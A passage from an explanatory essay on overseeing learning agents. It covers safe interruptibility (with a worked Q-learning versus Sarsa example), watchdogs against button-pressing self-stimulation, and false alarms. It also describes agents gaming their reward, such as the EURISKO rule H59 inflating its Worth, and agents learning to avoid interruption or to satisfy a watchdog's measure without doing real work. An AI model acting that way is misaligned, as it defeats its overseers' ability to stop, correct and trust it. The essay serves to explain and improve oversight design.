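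One incident during development comes closer. The researchers had added a test rule that told the superego to have the agent write a poem about trees. The superego complied at first, but began to refuse when users triggered the rule repeatedly within a short time, apparently treating the repetition as suspicious. A supervising language model can evidently react to repetition without being told to look for it. But this was a single informal observation, and since nobody designed the behavior, it may also disappear unexpectedly.

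### What an agent learns from being stopped

Interruptions change an agent's experience, and therefore what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or go outside to carry boxes in. The outdoor work matters more, but when it rains, a person stops the robot outside and brings it in. The robot then gets less reward from going out than it would without the interruptions, so it may learn to stay indoors even on dry days.

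Whether it does depends on the learning rule. Two common rules update the value of an action towards these targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose stepping outside earns nothing, fetching a box is then worth 10, going home is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. It rains half the time, and the override then makes the robot go home. Q-learning values stepping outside at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it uses the value of the best available action even when the override forces another. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually takes, which gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If indoor work is worth 6, a robot using Q-learning goes out and one using Sarsa stays in.

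Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns what would have been best without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning has this property under suitable conditions, and that Sarsa lacks it but can acquire it with a small change. An idealised agent that plans over all deterministic computable worlds can also have it, if it explores in the right way. One condition is that interruptions must sometimes fail to take effect during learning, so the agent still learns what happens when nobody stops it.

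The result covers a watchdog that replaces the agent's action, but not one that cuts the power. If the Q-learner steps outside and its next observation is that it is back at its dock with no reward, its update will attribute this to stepping outside, and the value will fall to about 4.5, as with Sarsa. To prevent this, the designer has to mark such episodes as interruptions and leave them out of the learning.

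Ignoring interruptions is a serious drawback, though, in a learner that self-stimulates. When the watchdog stops the robot at the button, the robot keeps valuing the button as much as if it had not been stopped. If the watchdog resets the robot after every 100 presses and the robot needs five steps to walk back, it will still spend 95% of its time pressing. The robot's return to the button is the same kind of relapse as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of addiction.

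A learner that takes interruptions into account may stop pressing the button, because pressing it now leads to an interruption. But the watchdog's measure then in effect becomes part of the reward, and the robot will learn to satisfy it whether or not the floor is clean.

A reset therefore has to change something besides the robot's position. The designers could remove the button, correct the reward, or retrain the agent so that the button loses its value. Restoring a copy of the agent from before it found the button only delays the problem. If the agent took about 1,000 days to find the button by chance, and nothing else has changed, it will take about another 1,000 on average to find it again.

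### False alarms and the last watcher

Since self-stimulating loops should be rare in a well-designed agent, most alarms may be false. Suppose an agent is stuck in 1 of every 1,000 checks. A watchdog that catches 95% of real loops and wrongly flags 1% of healthy behaviour will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. If it acts only after two alarms in a row, and its errors are independent, the share of false alarms among those it acts on drops from 91% to about 10%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a slow, legitimate project will look stuck at both checks.

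False alarms waste time, and Watson and colleagues note that each needless refusal can also erode the user's confidence in the system. An operator who has seen ten false alarms will be tempted to turn the watchdog off. Graded responses can help. The watchdog might pause the agent and ask a person before resetting it, and reset it automatically only when waiting would be dangerous.

Watchdogs still face Sarma's regress, in which every watcher needs a watcher. Engineers end it with a part simple enough to inspect completely, such as the timer. But the timer is simple because it detects only that signals have stopped, and judging whether an agent is doing useful work is more complicated. A designer can divide the job between a complicated evaluator, which inspects the results and renews the agent's permission to continue, and a simple timer, which stops the agent when the permission runs out.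 This stops the agent if the evaluator crashes, but the timer can't help if the evaluator wrongly approves everything, so somebody still has to check the evaluator.

Lenat monitored EURISKO himself. After about every 12 hours of running, he went through the program's output, removed rules he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. Work on the fleets took some 1,300 hours of computing, so he must have done this around a hundred times. A person also caught H59, because its Worth of 999 looked too good and he checked how the rule had got it.
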